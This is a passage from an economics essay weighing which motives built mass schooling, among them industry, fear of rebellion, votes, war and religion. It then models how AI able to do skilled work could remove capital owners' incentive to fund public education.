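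Defenders of Galor and Moav could fairly reply that these figures come from just before Sweden's industrial breakthrough, when, in their model, owners of capital would not yet have much use for schools. They could add that each parish paid for most of its own schooling, so the free-rider problem would have discouraged local factory owners from funding schools for workers who could then leave. Neither reply explains why landowners, whose labourers could leave just as easily, spent so much. Andersson and Berger point to the landowners' traditional role as patrons and their worry about a growing class of landless labourers, motives that have little to do with productive skill.

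Sweden may be unusual. Other research that Andersson and Berger review found lower literacy in parts of Spain where access to land was more unequal, and resistance to school funding among local elites in colonial Korea. But Swedish and English landowners may both have been content to fund schools that they or their church controlled. In Sweden the parish council ran the schools, and large landowners could dominate the council. English landowners paid for Anglican schools while they fought the School Boards.

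### What factory owners did

Some English manufacturers ran schools for the children who worked for them, though often because the Factory Acts of 1802 and 1833 required certain employers to provide schooling. The authorities enforced these laws poorly, and the schools were neither common nor popular. Employers had a reason to resist, since children could not work while they were in class.

Galor and Moav acknowledge that unions, not employers, did most of the campaigning for child-labour laws. They suggest that the unions may have succeeded only because industrialists had become less opposed, which would fit a growing need for educated workers. That may be right, but weaker opposition to these laws does not show that employers wanted to pay for schools.

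In early industrial England, schooling did not spread where the new machines did. de Pleijt, Nuvolari and Weisdorf, in *Human Capital Formation During the First Industrial Revolution*, compared counties by the number of steam engines installed by 1800. Westmorland had no steam engines but five times as many primary schools per person as neighbouring Lancashire, which had 265 engines. Such a contrast could have many causes, so the team used the presence of coal-bearing rock, which made engines cheap to run, to isolate the effect of the engines.

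They estimate that going from no steam engines to the number per person in Yorkshire's West Riding, an early industrial centre, would have cut the number of primary schools per person by 64% and lowered literacy among women. But it would also have reduced the share of unskilled workers by 13 percentage points. Steam created work for engineers, millwrights and many people with middling skills, who evidently did not learn those skills at primary school. Galor and Moav say that early industry had little use for schooling, and these results suggest that it also did schooling some harm.

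In nineteenth-century France, by contrast, steam engines raised basic literacy and numeracy, according to Franck and Galor's *Technology-Skill Complementarity in Early Phases of Industrialisation* (2022). To separate the effect of the engines from other advantages of industrial regions, they used each region's distance from Fresnes-sur-Escaut, the northern town from which steam power spread. But the engines did not increase the share of the population attending middle and high schools.

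Even the gain in literacy may not have lasted. *Flowers of evil?*, a companion study by Franck and Galor, concludes that early industrialisation made French regions poorer in the long run. Those regions had adopted machines that suited unskilled workers, which held back education and left less reason to adopt technology requiring more skill later. A region's first machines could thus leave its workers with too few skills for later ones, and no owner acted to prevent this.

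None of these steam-engine studies measures what owners wanted. If literacy rises near a steam engine, the owner may have lobbied for a school, or parents may have noticed that the better jobs went to people who could read.

### Primary, technical and secondary schools

The claim that industrialists were behind mass primary schooling fits England best, where industry came before mass schooling. Elsewhere, schooling often came first. About 60% of Prussian children aged 6 to 14 were already in primary school in 1816, when the country had very little industry. In Sweden, enrolment rose from under 40% in 1847 to nearly 90% in 1874, but the industrial breakthrough came only at the end of that period. Galor and Moav accept that religion, social order and military strength lay behind much early schooling, and claim only that industry's needs drove the large reforms of the later nineteenth century.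 Industrialists were therefore at most one of several groups behind primary schooling, and they joined a movement that others had begun.

Direct evidence shows that industrialists funded technical education. In Belgium, local industrialists financed industrial schools from 1818. Dutch industrialists and entrepreneurs founded and funded such schools from the 1830s, and later pressed the state to support them. In France, industrial societies paid for schools that taught chemistry, design, weaving, spinning and commerce. German industrialists offered universities money to teach more of the technology they needed. In several cases, employers paid through an association, which would have eased the free-rider problem because members shared both the cost and the trained workers.

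These schools taught what particular industries could use, and employers could support them without caring whether everyone else learnt to read. Belgium had industrial schools for most of a century before it made primary education compulsory, and 19% of its people were still illiterate when it did.

General secondary schooling lies somewhere between the two. In Prussia, secondary enrolment grew sixfold between 1870 and 1911 while schools gave more time to mathematics and science, as a growing industrial economy might require. In England, a royal commission recommended in 1882 that secondary schools teach technical and scientific subjects, more than a decade after James Kitson's evidence to Parliament. State secondary schools arrived only with the Balfour Act of 1902. If English industrialists badly wanted those schools, they either had less power than the theory supposes or were not eager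 to pay the taxes for them.

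## What other motives built mass schooling?

Mass schooling came before industry in countries such as Prussia and Sweden, where kings, ministers, generals, priests and parents had their own reasons to want schools. If those reasons never depended on profitable workers, they could remain after skill stops being profitable, though they might support a different kind of schooling.

### Fear of rebellion

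In *Education or Indoctrination?*, the political scientist Paglayan (2022) argues that fear of the poor led many governments in Europe and Latin America to expand primary schooling. Schools could teach children to be content with their place in life and to expect punishment for breaking rules. Years of following a timetable and marching quietly between rooms could also make compliance a habit. But these benefits would take a generation to arrive, and in peaceful times many elites thought schooling cost too much. Paglayan thinks violent revolts changed their minds. A revolt could show rulers that the masses were more dangerous than they had assumed, and sometimes that the police would join the rebels.

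Paglayan tested this on 40 countries between 1828 and 2015, 23 of which had a civil war and enrolment figures from before and after it. She used an event study, which aligns countries by the number of years since an event instead of by calendar date. For each year from ten before the start of a war to twenty after it, she estimated how much enrolment had changed relative to the year just before the war. She subtracted the change over the same period in countries that had not yet had a civil war. For example, if enrolment rose by 15 percentage points in a country that had a civil war and by 4 points in the others, the effect would be 11 points.

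In twelve of the wars, the government was undemocratic before, during and after the fighting. About 20% of children in those countries were in primary school before the war, and Paglayan estimates that the war raised that share by 11.2 percentage points within twenty years. Enrolment had previously followed roughly parallel trends in countries with and without a war, so it was probably not already rising faster in the countries that had one. Banking crises had no similar effect, which suggests that rulers were responding to disorder in particular rather than to national emergencies in general.

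But civil wars often coincide with other upheavals, so the estimate would include the effects of anything else that changed at the same time. Enrolment depends on whether parents send their children as well as on whether governments build schools. Paglayan acknowledges both problems. Even if the estimate is exactly right, 11 percentage points is a small part of the rise from 20% of children to nearly all.

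Her study of Chile gives better evidence about motives. In January 1859 radical liberals in Atacama, a northern mining province, led a revolt against the conservative president, Manuel Montt. They wanted lower taxes on copper and silver exports, a weaker presidency and no Church involvement in state affairs. The rebels at first outnumbered government forces four to one, and Montt did not defeat them until May. Congress had failed to pass national school bills in 1843 and 1849, but it passed one in 1860. The central government became the main provider and funder of primary schools. Detailed rules followed in 1863, and over the next decade enrolment rose from 12.3% to 19%.

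Much of the expansion took place in Atacama. Paglayan estimates that the province would have had 26% fewer primary schools if it had not challenged the government. Neighbouring Coquimbo also mined copper and silver, but the government had beaten the rebels there easily and expanded schooling much less. A government that mainly wanted better miners would have had as much reason to build schools in Coquimbo. The schools don't look like a concession to the rebels either, because the rebels opposed Church influence and the new curriculum included Christian doctrine.

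Montt had mentioned primary schools only briefly when he opened Congress in 1857 and 1858. A month after the war ended, he told Congress that its most urgent task was to set up schools to correct the "bad habits" of the masses. A president asking for money will use whatever argument is likely to work, so the speech may not reveal everything Montt wanted. But it suggests that fear of disorder was what would persuade the Chilean elite to pay.

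France has a similar history. After popular unrest between 1830 and 1832, the education minister, François Guizot, got a law passed in 1833 that required towns to maintain a primary school. Guizot thought that people who had learnt as children to respect the sovereign and its laws would be "a guarantee of rest and order". By Paglayan's figures, enrolment rose from 32% in 1832 to 71% by 1848. Galor and Moav's figures are lower, but they also show rapid growth before 1850.

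Paglayan's book *Raised to Obey* (2024) extended the argument to food riots, peasant revolts and more recent conflicts. In *Is Education Always a Form of Dominance?*, Matus agrees that the spread of primary schools was connected to law and order, but objects that the book portrays teachers, parents and pupils as having almost no power to change what schools did. In the Austro-Hungarian Empire, for instance, Czech-language schools became a means of cultural revival. In Education Next's *The Exceptionally Important Role of American Schools*, the historian Jonathan Zimmerman asks who counts as the elite and how we can know what motivated them. He adds that many poor families wanted schools because they hoped to improve their lives.

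Paglayan claims only that rulers wanted schools to make people obedient. The objections about teachers and families are weaker against that claim than against the claim that schools succeeded. But enthusiastic parents do make enrolment a less reliable sign of what rulers wanted.

### Votes for the poor

Workers' votes came too late to explain most of the rise of primary schooling in England and France. *The Non-Democratic Roots of Mass Education* (Paglayan, 2021) found that democracy had little effect on primary enrolment across 109 countries over two centuries. On average, 70% of children were in primary school just before a country first became democratic. In Europe and Latin America, central governments had begun to fund, run or regulate primary schools about a century before their countries became democratic.

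Once Paglayan allows for the worldwide trend in enrolment, she can't distinguish the effect of democracy from zero. Earlier studies found a larger effect because enrolment usually rises after a country becomes democratic. She too gets an increase of about 30 percentage points when she compares countries only with their own past, but enrolment was also rising in dictatorships.

Democratisation raised primary enrolment only in countries where most children had been out of school beforehand, and only on two of Paglayan's three measures of democracy. These were a quarter of the countries that democratised. In the rest, the typical voter's children already had a primary school, so a politician could win few votes by promising one. Secondary enrolment tended to rise after democratisation, especially after 1945. Voters seem to have asked for the secondary schools they lacked rather than primary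 schools for the minority still without them.

The economic historian Peter Lindert thinks votes mattered much more. In *Explaining the Rise of Mass Public Schooling*, Lindert (2004) concludes that voting rights played a central role, and that poor children got little help from taxpayers where only people with substantial property had a political voice. Germany is an awkward case for this view. In *The Rise of Mass Public Schooling before 1914*, another chapter of the same book, Lindert (2004) recognises that German states led the world in elementary education from 1815 until about 1860, when the United States and several other countries overtook them in enrolment.

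Part of the disagreement comes from what each scholar compares. Paglayan asks whether enrolment in a country sped up after it crossed a national threshold, such as holding competitive elections in which most men could vote. That test can miss the influence of people who won the vote earlier, or who could vote only in their own town. Comparisons between countries capture more of these lasting differences, but more democratic countries also differ from others in many other ways. *Historical Origins of Schooling* (Gallego 2008) compared countries, accounting for income, and found that political institutions helped explain why some had more schooling than others. The published version (2010) found that decentralised government raised the more advanced levels of schooling.

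Broader local voting rights did not always raise school spending, either. In nineteenth-century Sweden, parishes where more people could vote spent less on schools. National democracy therefore can't explain most of the rise in primary schooling, but voters probably had a strong influence on who paid for schools and how far schooling extended beyond the primary years.

*The Dawn of Mass Schooling before 1914* (Lindert 2021) also raises a problem for the skill motive. Lindert writes that basic schooling already promised high returns in eighteenth-century Britain and the Netherlands, partly because commerce was growing, yet both countries waited at least a century and a half to provide it for the masses. He blames the delay partly on disputes over church schools, but more on people with political voice, who resisted paying taxes to educate other people's children.

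In Galor and Moav's model, owners support a school tax as soon as it makes them richer. Defenders of the model could explain Britain's delay in funding schools by arguing that landowners held much of the power and gained little from skilled workers, or that most of the return went to the pupils. But either explanation makes the theory less reassuring, because schooling can be well worth its cost to a country and still go unfunded if the people who decide would receive too little of the gain.

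### Armies and rival states

A ruler who fears a neighbour may want soldiers who can read orders, or citizens who feel they have a country to defend. In *Education and Military Rivalry*, Aghion, Jaravel and colleagues (2014) looked for evidence of this motive in data on 137 countries between 1830 and 2001. Countries had about a tenth of a standard deviation more primary pupils per 10,000 inhabitants when they had a strategic rival, meaning a state that saw them as an enemy and could plausibly threaten them. Autocracies had more pupils than democracies facing the same threat, but democracies responded more strongly when a threat appeared. Among countries that went to war, those with more primary pupils beforehand were more likely to win.

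The statistics behind the main result are fragile. Enrolment changes slowly, so a hundred annual figures from one country contain much less information than figures from a hundred countries. When Aghion's team allowed for this, most of their results lost statistical significance. They also tried to separate cause from coincidence by using rivalries among a country's neighbours, which the country itself had not started. But this predictor is weak in a version covering all countries and years, according to an appendix to *Education and Military Rivalry*. The published paper, *Education and military rivalry* (Aghion, Jaravel and colleagues, 2019), also uses more cautious wording, describing investments in education only as "associated with" military threats.

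The history is more persuasive than the statistics. Prussia defeated France at Sedan in 1870, and many French people credited the Prussian schoolteacher with the victory. Jules Ferry, who became education minister in 1879, made public primary schools free in 1881 and attendance compulsory from age 6 to 13 in 1882. Schools taught children that their first duty was to defend the fatherland, and even gymnastics lessons were meant to produce good soldiers. Yet most French children were already in school before Sedan, and the law of 1833 was passed when France was at peace with its neighbours. The defeat helps to explain why schooling became universal and what it taught, but not how most of the schools began.

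In Japan, a foreign threat came much closer to the start of mass schooling. American warships forced the country to open to trade in the 1850s, and the leaders who took power in 1868 feared that a Western empire would take control of Japan. In 1872 they declared four years of schooling compulsory for every child. Many people hated the cost, and rioting taxpayers destroyed at least 2,000 schools, close to a tenth of the total. The government persisted, and the share of children in primary school rose from 28% in 1873 to 98% in 1910.

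It is hard to credit Japanese parents or industrialists with that. But Japan's leaders wanted to match the West's economic as well as its military strength, and skilled workers would help with both. Aghion and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell from their data whether governments facing a rival mainly wanted schools to teach arithmetic, discipline or patriotism.

### Kings, churches and control of the school

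Paglayan, following the historian James Melton, traces Frederick II of Prussia's interest in compulsory rural schooling to peasant rebellions in the 1740s and 1750s. Frederick wanted country teachers to instruct children in religion and morals, and to educate them "far enough that they neither steal nor murder". He approved plans for such schooling in 1754, before the Seven Years War began, although his similar decree of 1763 looks like another military reform because it came at the war's end.

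Religion gave these lessons much of their force. Frederick's advisers wanted children to learn that resisting authority meant rebelling against God. Johann Felbiger, one of the reformers, thought beatings and threats would not be enough. He believed pupils had to be convinced that the schoolmaster was right, so that they would obey even when nobody could force them. Officials from many countries later came to see the results, including Horace Mann from the United States and Domingo Sarmiento, an Argentine whose writing spread the idea of moral education in Chile.

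Church and state could both want children in school and still fight over who should teach them. In the mid-nineteenth century, municipalities or parishes controlled primary schools almost everywhere. Ansell and Lindvall (2013), in *The Political Origins of Primary Education Systems*, studied how this changed in 27 countries between 1870 and 1939. They found that liberals and social democrats centralised schools in democracies to weaken local elites and often the clergy. Right-wing authoritarian parties also centralised schools in dictatorships, where fascists in particular wanted to create a new national consciousness.

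Churches kept more control of schools in countries with an established church, where the clergy were already part of the state administration. Elsewhere the conflict could end in a bargain. Except in Denmark, governments paid for private schools only where Catholics were a large but not completely dominant group. In the Netherlands, public money for religious schools helped settle a long dispute between denominations.

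Ansell and Lindvall studied control of schools, so their findings don't explain why enrolment rose. But they do make it harder to believe that most politicians cared mainly about job skills. A mill owner who needs workers to read instructions has little reason to mind whether a priest or a civil servant teaches them, but it matters a great deal to people who want children to grow up Catholic, republican or fascist.

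### Towns that taxed themselves

Neither the story about industrialists nor the one about frightened rulers fits the United States very well. Goldin and Katz (2003), in *The "Virtues" of the Past*, report that American enrolment rates were the highest in the world by the middle of the nineteenth century. By the early twentieth century, the United States had mass education at every level, and no other country caught up until the last quarter of that century. Goldin and Katz attribute this partly to open access, a forgiving system, and public funding by small districts that raised their own money.

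American parents had a stronger reason than industrialists to pay for local schools, because children who moved away took their skills with them. Local taxes also spread the cost, so a couple with four children at school paid less than the full cost of their schooling, and neighbours whose children had grown up kept contributing.

Go and Lindert compared the northern states with the South and most of Europe in 1850. Northern schools cost less relative to income, and local governments had more freedom to act. Voting power was also spread more widely, especially in the countryside. Within and between regions, places with more widely spread voting power gave schools more tax support and had higher enrolment.

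The order of events supports this account. Zimmerman points out that almost all white men could vote by the 1830s, when the movement for public "common schools" began. The American Civil War did not produce the kind of state school-building that Paglayan finds after conflicts elsewhere. Southern states did set up their first school systems after the war, but under pressure from African Americans who had just gained the vote. Most Black Southerners later lost the vote, and philanthropists rather than state officials became the region's main school builders.

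American leaders had worried about disorder too. Paglayan cites research linking some of the first state school laws to tax revolts in the 1780s and 1790s, after which leaders wanted white citizens to express discontent through elections. In Yale Alumni Magazine's *Educating a democracy*, the political scientist Kenneth Scheve notes that many early American thinkers feared democracy would fail unless citizens learnt how to think about the public good. That fear gave people a reason to teach independent judgement, and to fund schools even where no employer needed educated workers.

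*Why the United States Led in Education*, by Goldin and Katz, places the later expansion of secondary schools between 1910 and 1940. The skill motive was probably strong in this period, but it belonged mainly to families who hoped that more schooling would lead to a better job. These families would keep paying even if no industrialist lobbied for schools, but they would have less reason to if employers stopped paying more for educated workers.

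### What the different schools taught

Rulers who wanted obedience usually wanted only a little schooling. Paglayan notes that education for the poor normally ended with primary school, while secondary schools and universities served the upper classes. To keep pupils from learning to question their place, central governments set the curriculum, chose the textbooks and trained the teachers. One Chilean textbook told children that a subject "must obey and behave well".

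Paglayan suggests that this history helps explain why so much schooling today teaches so little. Across countries, she finds almost no correlation (0.07, where 1 is a perfect match) between young people's average years of schooling and the share who reach a satisfactory level in mathematics. The correlation between spending per pupil and that share is 0.26. These figures show that governments can fill classrooms without producing much skill. But they come from recent international tests, and we can't tell from them whether the cause is the motives of nineteenth-century rulers, poor management, or poverty at home.

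Schools built to instill loyalty could also teach real skills. According to Aghion and colleagues, literacy among Japanese men rose from 35% to 75% between 1865 and 1910, and among women from 8% to 68%. French literacy rose from 80% in 1870 to 96% in 1912, and the earlier figure includes many people who didn't understand what they read. Governments that feared a foreign army had a reason to check that lessons worked, because they needed soldiers with practical skills such as map reading. Children who learned to read from a catechism could also later read criticism of the church.

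Deliberate support for independent judgement came less from rulers than from people who expected to use it themselves or thought self-government depended on it. This motive had limits. American voters who valued public schools also allowed Southern states to take the vote from Black citizens who had fought for such schools.

### How much was due to the need for skill

The skill motive explains very little about primary schooling before about 1850. Concern for religion and order led to Prussia's schools and France's school law of 1833. Voters in the northern United States chose to tax themselves to fund schools.

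Industry's need for educated workers is a more plausible motive for mass schooling between 1850 and 1914, especially in England and Prussia, though France and Japan also had military motives. Industrialists may have brought mass primary education forward by some years or decades in England.

Employers had a stronger motive above primary level, where some paid for technical schools themselves. Families and voters seem to have pushed for general secondary schooling at least as hard as employers did.

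In the twentieth century, some governments pursued industrial skill more directly than any group of capitalists had. The Soviet Union greatly expanded primary schooling under Stalin because its Five Year Plans required skilled workers, and China followed in the 1950s. Both states also wanted pupils to be politically loyal. Galor and Moav's logic fits these cases well, even though the owner was a communist state. A government that owns nearly all the factories has no free-rider problem, because a worker who leaves one factory will probably take the skill to another state factory.

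## What happens to the owners' incentive when AI can do skilled work?

Owners and workers in Galor and Moav's model agree on the school tax only because the elasticity of substitution between machines and skill is exactly one. AI that can do skilled work could push that elasticity above one. Galor and Moav note in a footnote that owners would then want a lower tax than workers do.

### When machines replace skill more easily

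The grocer's vans and drivers can hardly replace each other. If drivers are plentiful, they earn little and van owners earn a lot from each van, so the owners want a larger number of trained drivers than the drivers themselves do. If vans can nearly drive themselves, extra drivers add little to what an owner earns from each van, and the owner would rather buy another van.

The earlier example shows roughly how large this effect is. Inherited wealth is still 2 and schooling adds skill as before, but output is now Y = (⅓K^ρ + ⅔H^ρ)^(1/ρ). The elasticity is 1/(1 − ρ), so it can differ from one.

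| Elasticity of substitution | School tax owners want | School tax workers want |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 65% | 13% |
| 1 | 35% | 35% |
| 2 | 0% | 72% |

Owners would give up nearly two thirds of their inheritance to fund schools if the elasticity were 0.5, but nothing if it were 2.

*Capital in the 22nd Century*, a 2025 essay by the economist Trammell and Dwarkesh Patel, argues that AI will take the economy from the top of this table to the bottom. It responds to Thomas Piketty, who held that the rich tend to pull ever further ahead because they save more and earn higher returns. Trammell and Patel think he was wrong about the past. As the rich accumulated machines, workers became scarcer relative to machines, so wages rose and returns fell. The essay cites a review of 77 studies, which found that capital does not easily replace labour, at least in the United States. But once robots and AI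 can do the work, more capital no longer makes workers scarce in any way that matters, and Piketty's prediction could come true.

### A model in which savings can buy skilled work

The following extension of Galor and Moav's model is this reference's own. It lets owners spend their savings on AI as well as on machines. A unit of savings spent on AI supplies *a* units of skilled labour, and output is

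Y = K^α · (H + aC)^(1−α)

C is spending on AI, the level of technology is set at one, and the other symbols mean what they did before. An adult who never went to school has one unit of skill, so at *a* = 0.5 a unit of spending on AI does half that person's work. The number *a* rises when a model becomes more capable or when the same model becomes cheaper.

*A Note on the Implications of Automation for Economic Growth* (Prettner, 2017) had already put capital of this kind into a growth model, as a perfect substitute for labour. *Automation, Economic Growth, and the Labor Share* (Heer and Irmen, 2019) found that this analysis failed to require both kinds of capital to earn the same return. They must, because savers can put their money into either.

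That rule settles the return on capital. A unit of AI earns a·w, since it does the work of *a* units of skill and each unit earns the wage w. A machine earns R. Owners who buy both must therefore find that a·w = R. Write k for machines per unit of skilled work, counting the work of people and AI together. The ratio of R to w is α/((1 − α)k), as in the original model, so

k = α / ((1 − α)a)

and R = α·k^(α−1). Workers' skill, H, appears in neither formula. Once owners are buying AI, *a* alone fixes the return on their capital, for a given α.

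Suppose a = 0.5 and there are no schools. Owners with wealth of 2 put 1.33 into machines and 0.67 into AI, and every unit earns 0.33. Now suppose workers gain an extra 0.2 units of skill at no cost. Owners move 0.13 from AI into machines, and every unit still earns 0.33, whereas in the original model the extra skill would make machines more profitable. Output rises by 0.13 and all of it goes to the workers, so owners have no objection to the extra skill but no reason to pay for it.

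### What owners gain and workers lose

| | Schooling, no AI | AI at a = 0.5, no schooling | AI at a = 2, no schooling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spending on schools | 0.70 | 0 | 0 |
| Spending on machines | 1.30 | 1.33 | 0.83 |
| Spending on AI | 0 | 0.67 | 1.17 |
| Output | 1.45 | 1.33 | 2.10 |
| Owners' income from capital and AI | 0.48 | 0.67 | 1.68 |
| Wages | 0.97 | 0.67 | 0.42 |

At a = 0.5, the economy produces less with AI than with schools. Owners still prefer AI because it raises their income by 38%. They keep everything AI earns, while the wages that schooling brings go to workers. At a = 2, AI makes the economy 45% richer than schooling would, but wages are less than half as high.

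Economists have known for two centuries that machinery could have this effect. David Ricardo told Parliament in 1819 that workers had little to fear from machines, but by 1821 he had changed his mind and wrote that replacing labour with machinery was "often very injurious to the interests of the class of labourers". Krugman (2026), in *Technology, Capital and Skills*, reads this as an early account of capital-biased technological change, which raises demand for capital and lowers demand for labour. If the bias is strong enough, wages fall while output grows. Economists still disagree about whether that happened in Ricardo's Britain. In the extension it happens because better AI raises the return on capital and lowers the wage for a unit of skill. If *a* grows tenfold, the return on capital rises 4.6 times and the wage falls by more than half.

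Owners stop wanting schools well before AI makes schooling wasteful. With AI and no schools, they earn ⅔(2a)^⅔ on their wealth of 2. Once *a* passes about 0.31, this is more than the 0.48 they would earn with schools, and the tax they want drops from 35% straight to zero. They wouldn't want even a small school budget, because it would cost them money without raising the return on capital as long as they were still buying AI.

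For the economy as a whole, the first unit spent on schools adds one unit of skill, while a unit spent on AI adds *a*, so some schooling raises output as long as *a* is below 1. When *a* is between 0.31 and 1, schools are worth their cost to the economy, but the people who would have to pay for them are better off without schools.

This gap exists because an owner can own AI but not another person's skill. Ray and Mookherjee's *Growth, Automation, and the Long Run Share of Labor* starts from a related difference, that people can keep adding to the machines they own but beyond some point can't multiply their own skill in the same way. In their model, as capital accumulates, more work is automated and labour's share of income falls towards zero, though wages may keep rising.

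### Wages tied to the price of computing

Restrepo (2025), in *We Won’t be Missed*, reaches a similar result from more general assumptions. Restrepo imagines an economy with artificial general intelligence, in which computing power, or "compute", can do every kind of work at some finite cost. Compute is limited at any moment but grows without end. Eventually it does all the work that growth depends on, and output becomes a simple sum. If people do nothing that compute doesn't also do, the formula is

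output = A × (compute + the compute needed to do people's work)

Here A is the output from one more unit of compute, which is also what the owner of that unit earns. It doesn't depend on how many people there are or how skilled they are. Restrepo's model doesn't include schools, but it implies, as the extension does, that an owner of compute earns nothing extra when somebody else's child learns mathematics.

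Workers still earn something, because compute is costly and a person who does a job saves the compute that AI would need to do it. But nobody will pay them more than that compute is worth. By the figures Restrepo cites, all the world's computers now have the raw computing power of between a thousand and a hundred thousand human brains. If compute reached the highest long-run estimate he gives, it would be more than 10^20 times the computing power of all living people's brains combined. Nearly all income would then go to the owners of compute.

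Restrepo argues that workers as a group can't earn less than they did before AI, because some of them could always set up a zone without it and produce as they used to. In the extension, however, wages at a = 2 are half what unschooled workers would have earned without AI. The results differ because people in an AI-free zone would need machines, and owners can earn more by using those machines alongside AI. Restrepo accepts that his argument fails when production needs other scarce inputs, though he expects AI to expand the supply of many of them.

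Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025), in *Discussion*, a reply to Restrepo, are less sure that workers will gain. They point out that today's economy is already partly automated, so comparing it with an economy without AI doesn't show how workers would fare from now on. They also cite research finding that wages have fallen when automation took over workers' most expert tasks. And they doubt that a society with extreme inequality would keep paying workers what they add to output, since the owners of AI could gain overwhelming political power.

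### Does labour have to become worthless?

In *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, the economist Albrecht (2026) argues that Trammell and Patel are too quick to assume an economy in which labour earns almost nothing. For labour's share to fall to zero, either machines must replace people perfectly in everything, or capital must keep growing faster than labour income forever. The second requires new capital to keep earning a high enough return however much capital already exists. AI hardware might lose 30% of its value each year as better hardware appears, and savers might want another 3% for waiting, so capital would have to earn more than 33% a year indefinitely. Albrecht thinks it more likely that the economy would spend a long time in between, with capital taking perhaps 50% to 70% of income and investment in human capital still bringing a return.

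That is a reasonable objection to the prediction about labour's share, but the owners' incentive can disappear much earlier. In the extension at a = 0.5, workers still receive half of all income and schooling still pays, but the return goes to the workers, so it gives owners no reason to fund schooling.

In *Dos Capital*, the blogger Zvi argues that Trammell and Patel assume, without saying so, that a world with such powerful AI would continue to support humanity at all. The extension makes the same assumption, and also assumes that today's owners will keep control of their AI.

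### Work that only people can do

The extension treats AI as a perfect substitute for skill, which may make the result starker. Suppose instead that two kinds of skilled work are essential and AI can do only one. If AI at a = 2 takes over that kind, people move into the other, where owners still depend on them.

With wealth of 2, owners want a school tax of 16% if AI can do a quarter of skilled work, measured by its share of income, and no tax if AI can do half. But greater wealth restores some of the incentive, because abundant machines and AI make the remaining human work more valuable. With wealth of 4, owners want a tax of 9% if AI can do half of skilled work, compared with 39% if there were no AI.

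Something similar happens if AI can do every job but replaces people imperfectly. In the version with an elasticity of 2, owners with wealth of 4 would accept a school tax of about 4%. *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (Yango, 2026) also models AI as an imperfect substitute and finds that it can raise wages. In that model, AI lowers wages only if it replaces labour much more easily than standard estimates suggest. Those estimates are based on older technology, though, and may be a poor guide to AI that can do a whole job.

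The owners' incentive can therefore partly return if some essential work still requires people. Restrepo doubts that such work would continue to require them. He calls work a "bottleneck" if growth can't continue without more of it, and gives energy, logistics and science as likely examples. If AI kept expanding everything else while people supplied a fixed amount of bottleneck work, that work would become so valuable that somebody would automate it. People might keep "supplementary" work, such as hospitality or the arts, which growth doesn't depend on. But the cost of automating that work would still limit its wages, and people becoming more skilled at it would not make compute more profitable.

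Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, leave more room for human work. They assume that work consists of tasks of differing complexity and that technology automates ever more complex ones. If there is no limit to the complexity of the tasks people can perform, and automation is slow enough, there will always be enough work and wages may rise forever. If there is a limit and AI reaches it, wages collapse. In their model, wages can also fall earlier if automation outpaces capital accumulation and leaves too many people competing for the remaining tasks.

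Even if AI leaves some tasks to people, owners may not have a reason to fund schooling for everyone. If those tasks are extremely complex, owners might want a long education only for the few people who could learn them. If the tasks need patience or steady hands, owners might not want much schooling for anyone. Owners would profit from broad schooling only if a large share of the population could learn the remaining work and needed school to learn it.

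Timing also weakens the owners' incentive. Restrepo describes a jagged transition in which people with skills that AI still lacks earn large premiums, until a new system suddenly eliminates the premium. While a premium lasts, owners would want more people with that skill. But a child who starts school today won't enter the workforce for more than a decade, and by then AI may have the skill.

### Scarce land and energy

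Thompson and colleagues note that AI would have to replace materials, space and energy as well as labour for Restrepo's results to hold in full. If it can't, a shortage of something like rare earth minerals may limit growth.

A shortage of this kind does not necessarily make people more useful. Trammell and Patel estimate that about 5% of world income goes to natural resources. If land takes 5% of income in the extension, owners still drop schooling at an *a* of about 0.31. More skilled workers would raise the rent on land, but so would more AI, and owners keep what the AI earns. Korinek and Suh find that scarce inputs that nobody can reproduce may even worsen the fall in wages.

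A severe shortage of electricity would change this result by limiting how much AI owners can buy. At a = 2, owners spend 1.17 on AI when there is no limit. If the shortage held that spending below about 0.23, they would again want more skilled people, and at a limit of 0.1 they would accept a school tax of 19%. This incentive would last only until owners could build more power stations.

### Owners who work or lend

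Owners in Galor and Moav's model also earn wages, so public schooling raises their own pay. This makes little difference when owners are few. If they make up a tenth of the population, the point at which they drop public schooling rises from 0.31 to 0.33. They could instead pay only for their own children's schooling, which would be worthwhile until *a* reached 1.

Letting workers borrow against their future pay makes a much bigger difference. At a = 0.5, families would borrow 0.70 per child, the same as the tax provided in the original model. Owners would earn 0.74 from their machines and loans, compared with 0.67 from machines and AI. Workers would keep 0.71 after repaying the loans, compared with 0.67 without schooling. Both sides gain because lending, unlike a school tax, gives owners a share of the return on skill.

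Lenders would finance schooling in this way until *a* reached 1, if they could collect the debts. The state might collect them through the tax system. But borrowing would become risky if AI improved quickly. A student who borrowed 0.70 when *a* was 0.5 and started work when *a* was 2 would keep only 0.38 after repaying the loan, less than the 0.42 that someone who had never gone to school would earn.

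### If workers set the tax

Workers with enough political power could fund schools without the owners' support. At a = 0.5 they would choose the old tax of 35%, which would restore the results in the first column of the table. Output would rise from 1.33 to 1.45, and owners' income would fall from 0.67 to 0.48. Schools would then depend on workers' power over owners, whereas in the original model both groups wanted them.

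The owners might also take their capital abroad. Today skilled workers help a country attract investment, but Trammell and Patel expect that under full automation robot factories could go anywhere, including places with few people or little education. Even a tax that owners couldn't escape by moving might discourage them from saving. Albrecht argues that the economy would then have less capital, and that workers would bear much of the cost through lower wages.

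Once *a* is above 1, workers who cared only about income wouldn't choose schools over cash payments anyway. At *a* = 2, if the government could spend tax money only on schools, these workers would want a tax of 76%. This would raise wages from 0.42 to 0.81, but it would cut output from 2.10 to 1.21 and leave owners with 0.40. If the government instead let owners invest in AI, left them with the same 0.40, and gave the rest of their income to workers as cash, workers would have 1.70 in total.

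## Is AI replacing human skill or raising its value so far?

In the extended model, owners stop wanting schools once a unit of savings spent on AI does about a third of an unschooled worker's work. Nobody can measure this ratio directly in a real economy, partly because AI does some jobs well and others badly. But we can look at what AI can do and whether firms still hire and pay the people whose work it could do.

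### How well AI does skilled work

AI's abilities are growing fast. *Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) cites figures showing that AI's score on software engineering benchmarks rose from 4.4% in 2023 to 71.7% in 2024. It also cites a 2025 study by Patwardhan and colleagues in which AI did at least as well as industry professionals nearly half the time on a set of economically valuable tasks. Models have improved since then, and a given level of performance now costs less.

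AI can do well on set tasks without being able to do a whole job. As long as it sometimes falls short of a good professional, an employer needs somebody who can recognise a weak result, and AI complements that person's skill. But where mistakes do little harm, a firm might accept slightly worse work for a small fraction of a salary.

### Fewer jobs for young workers

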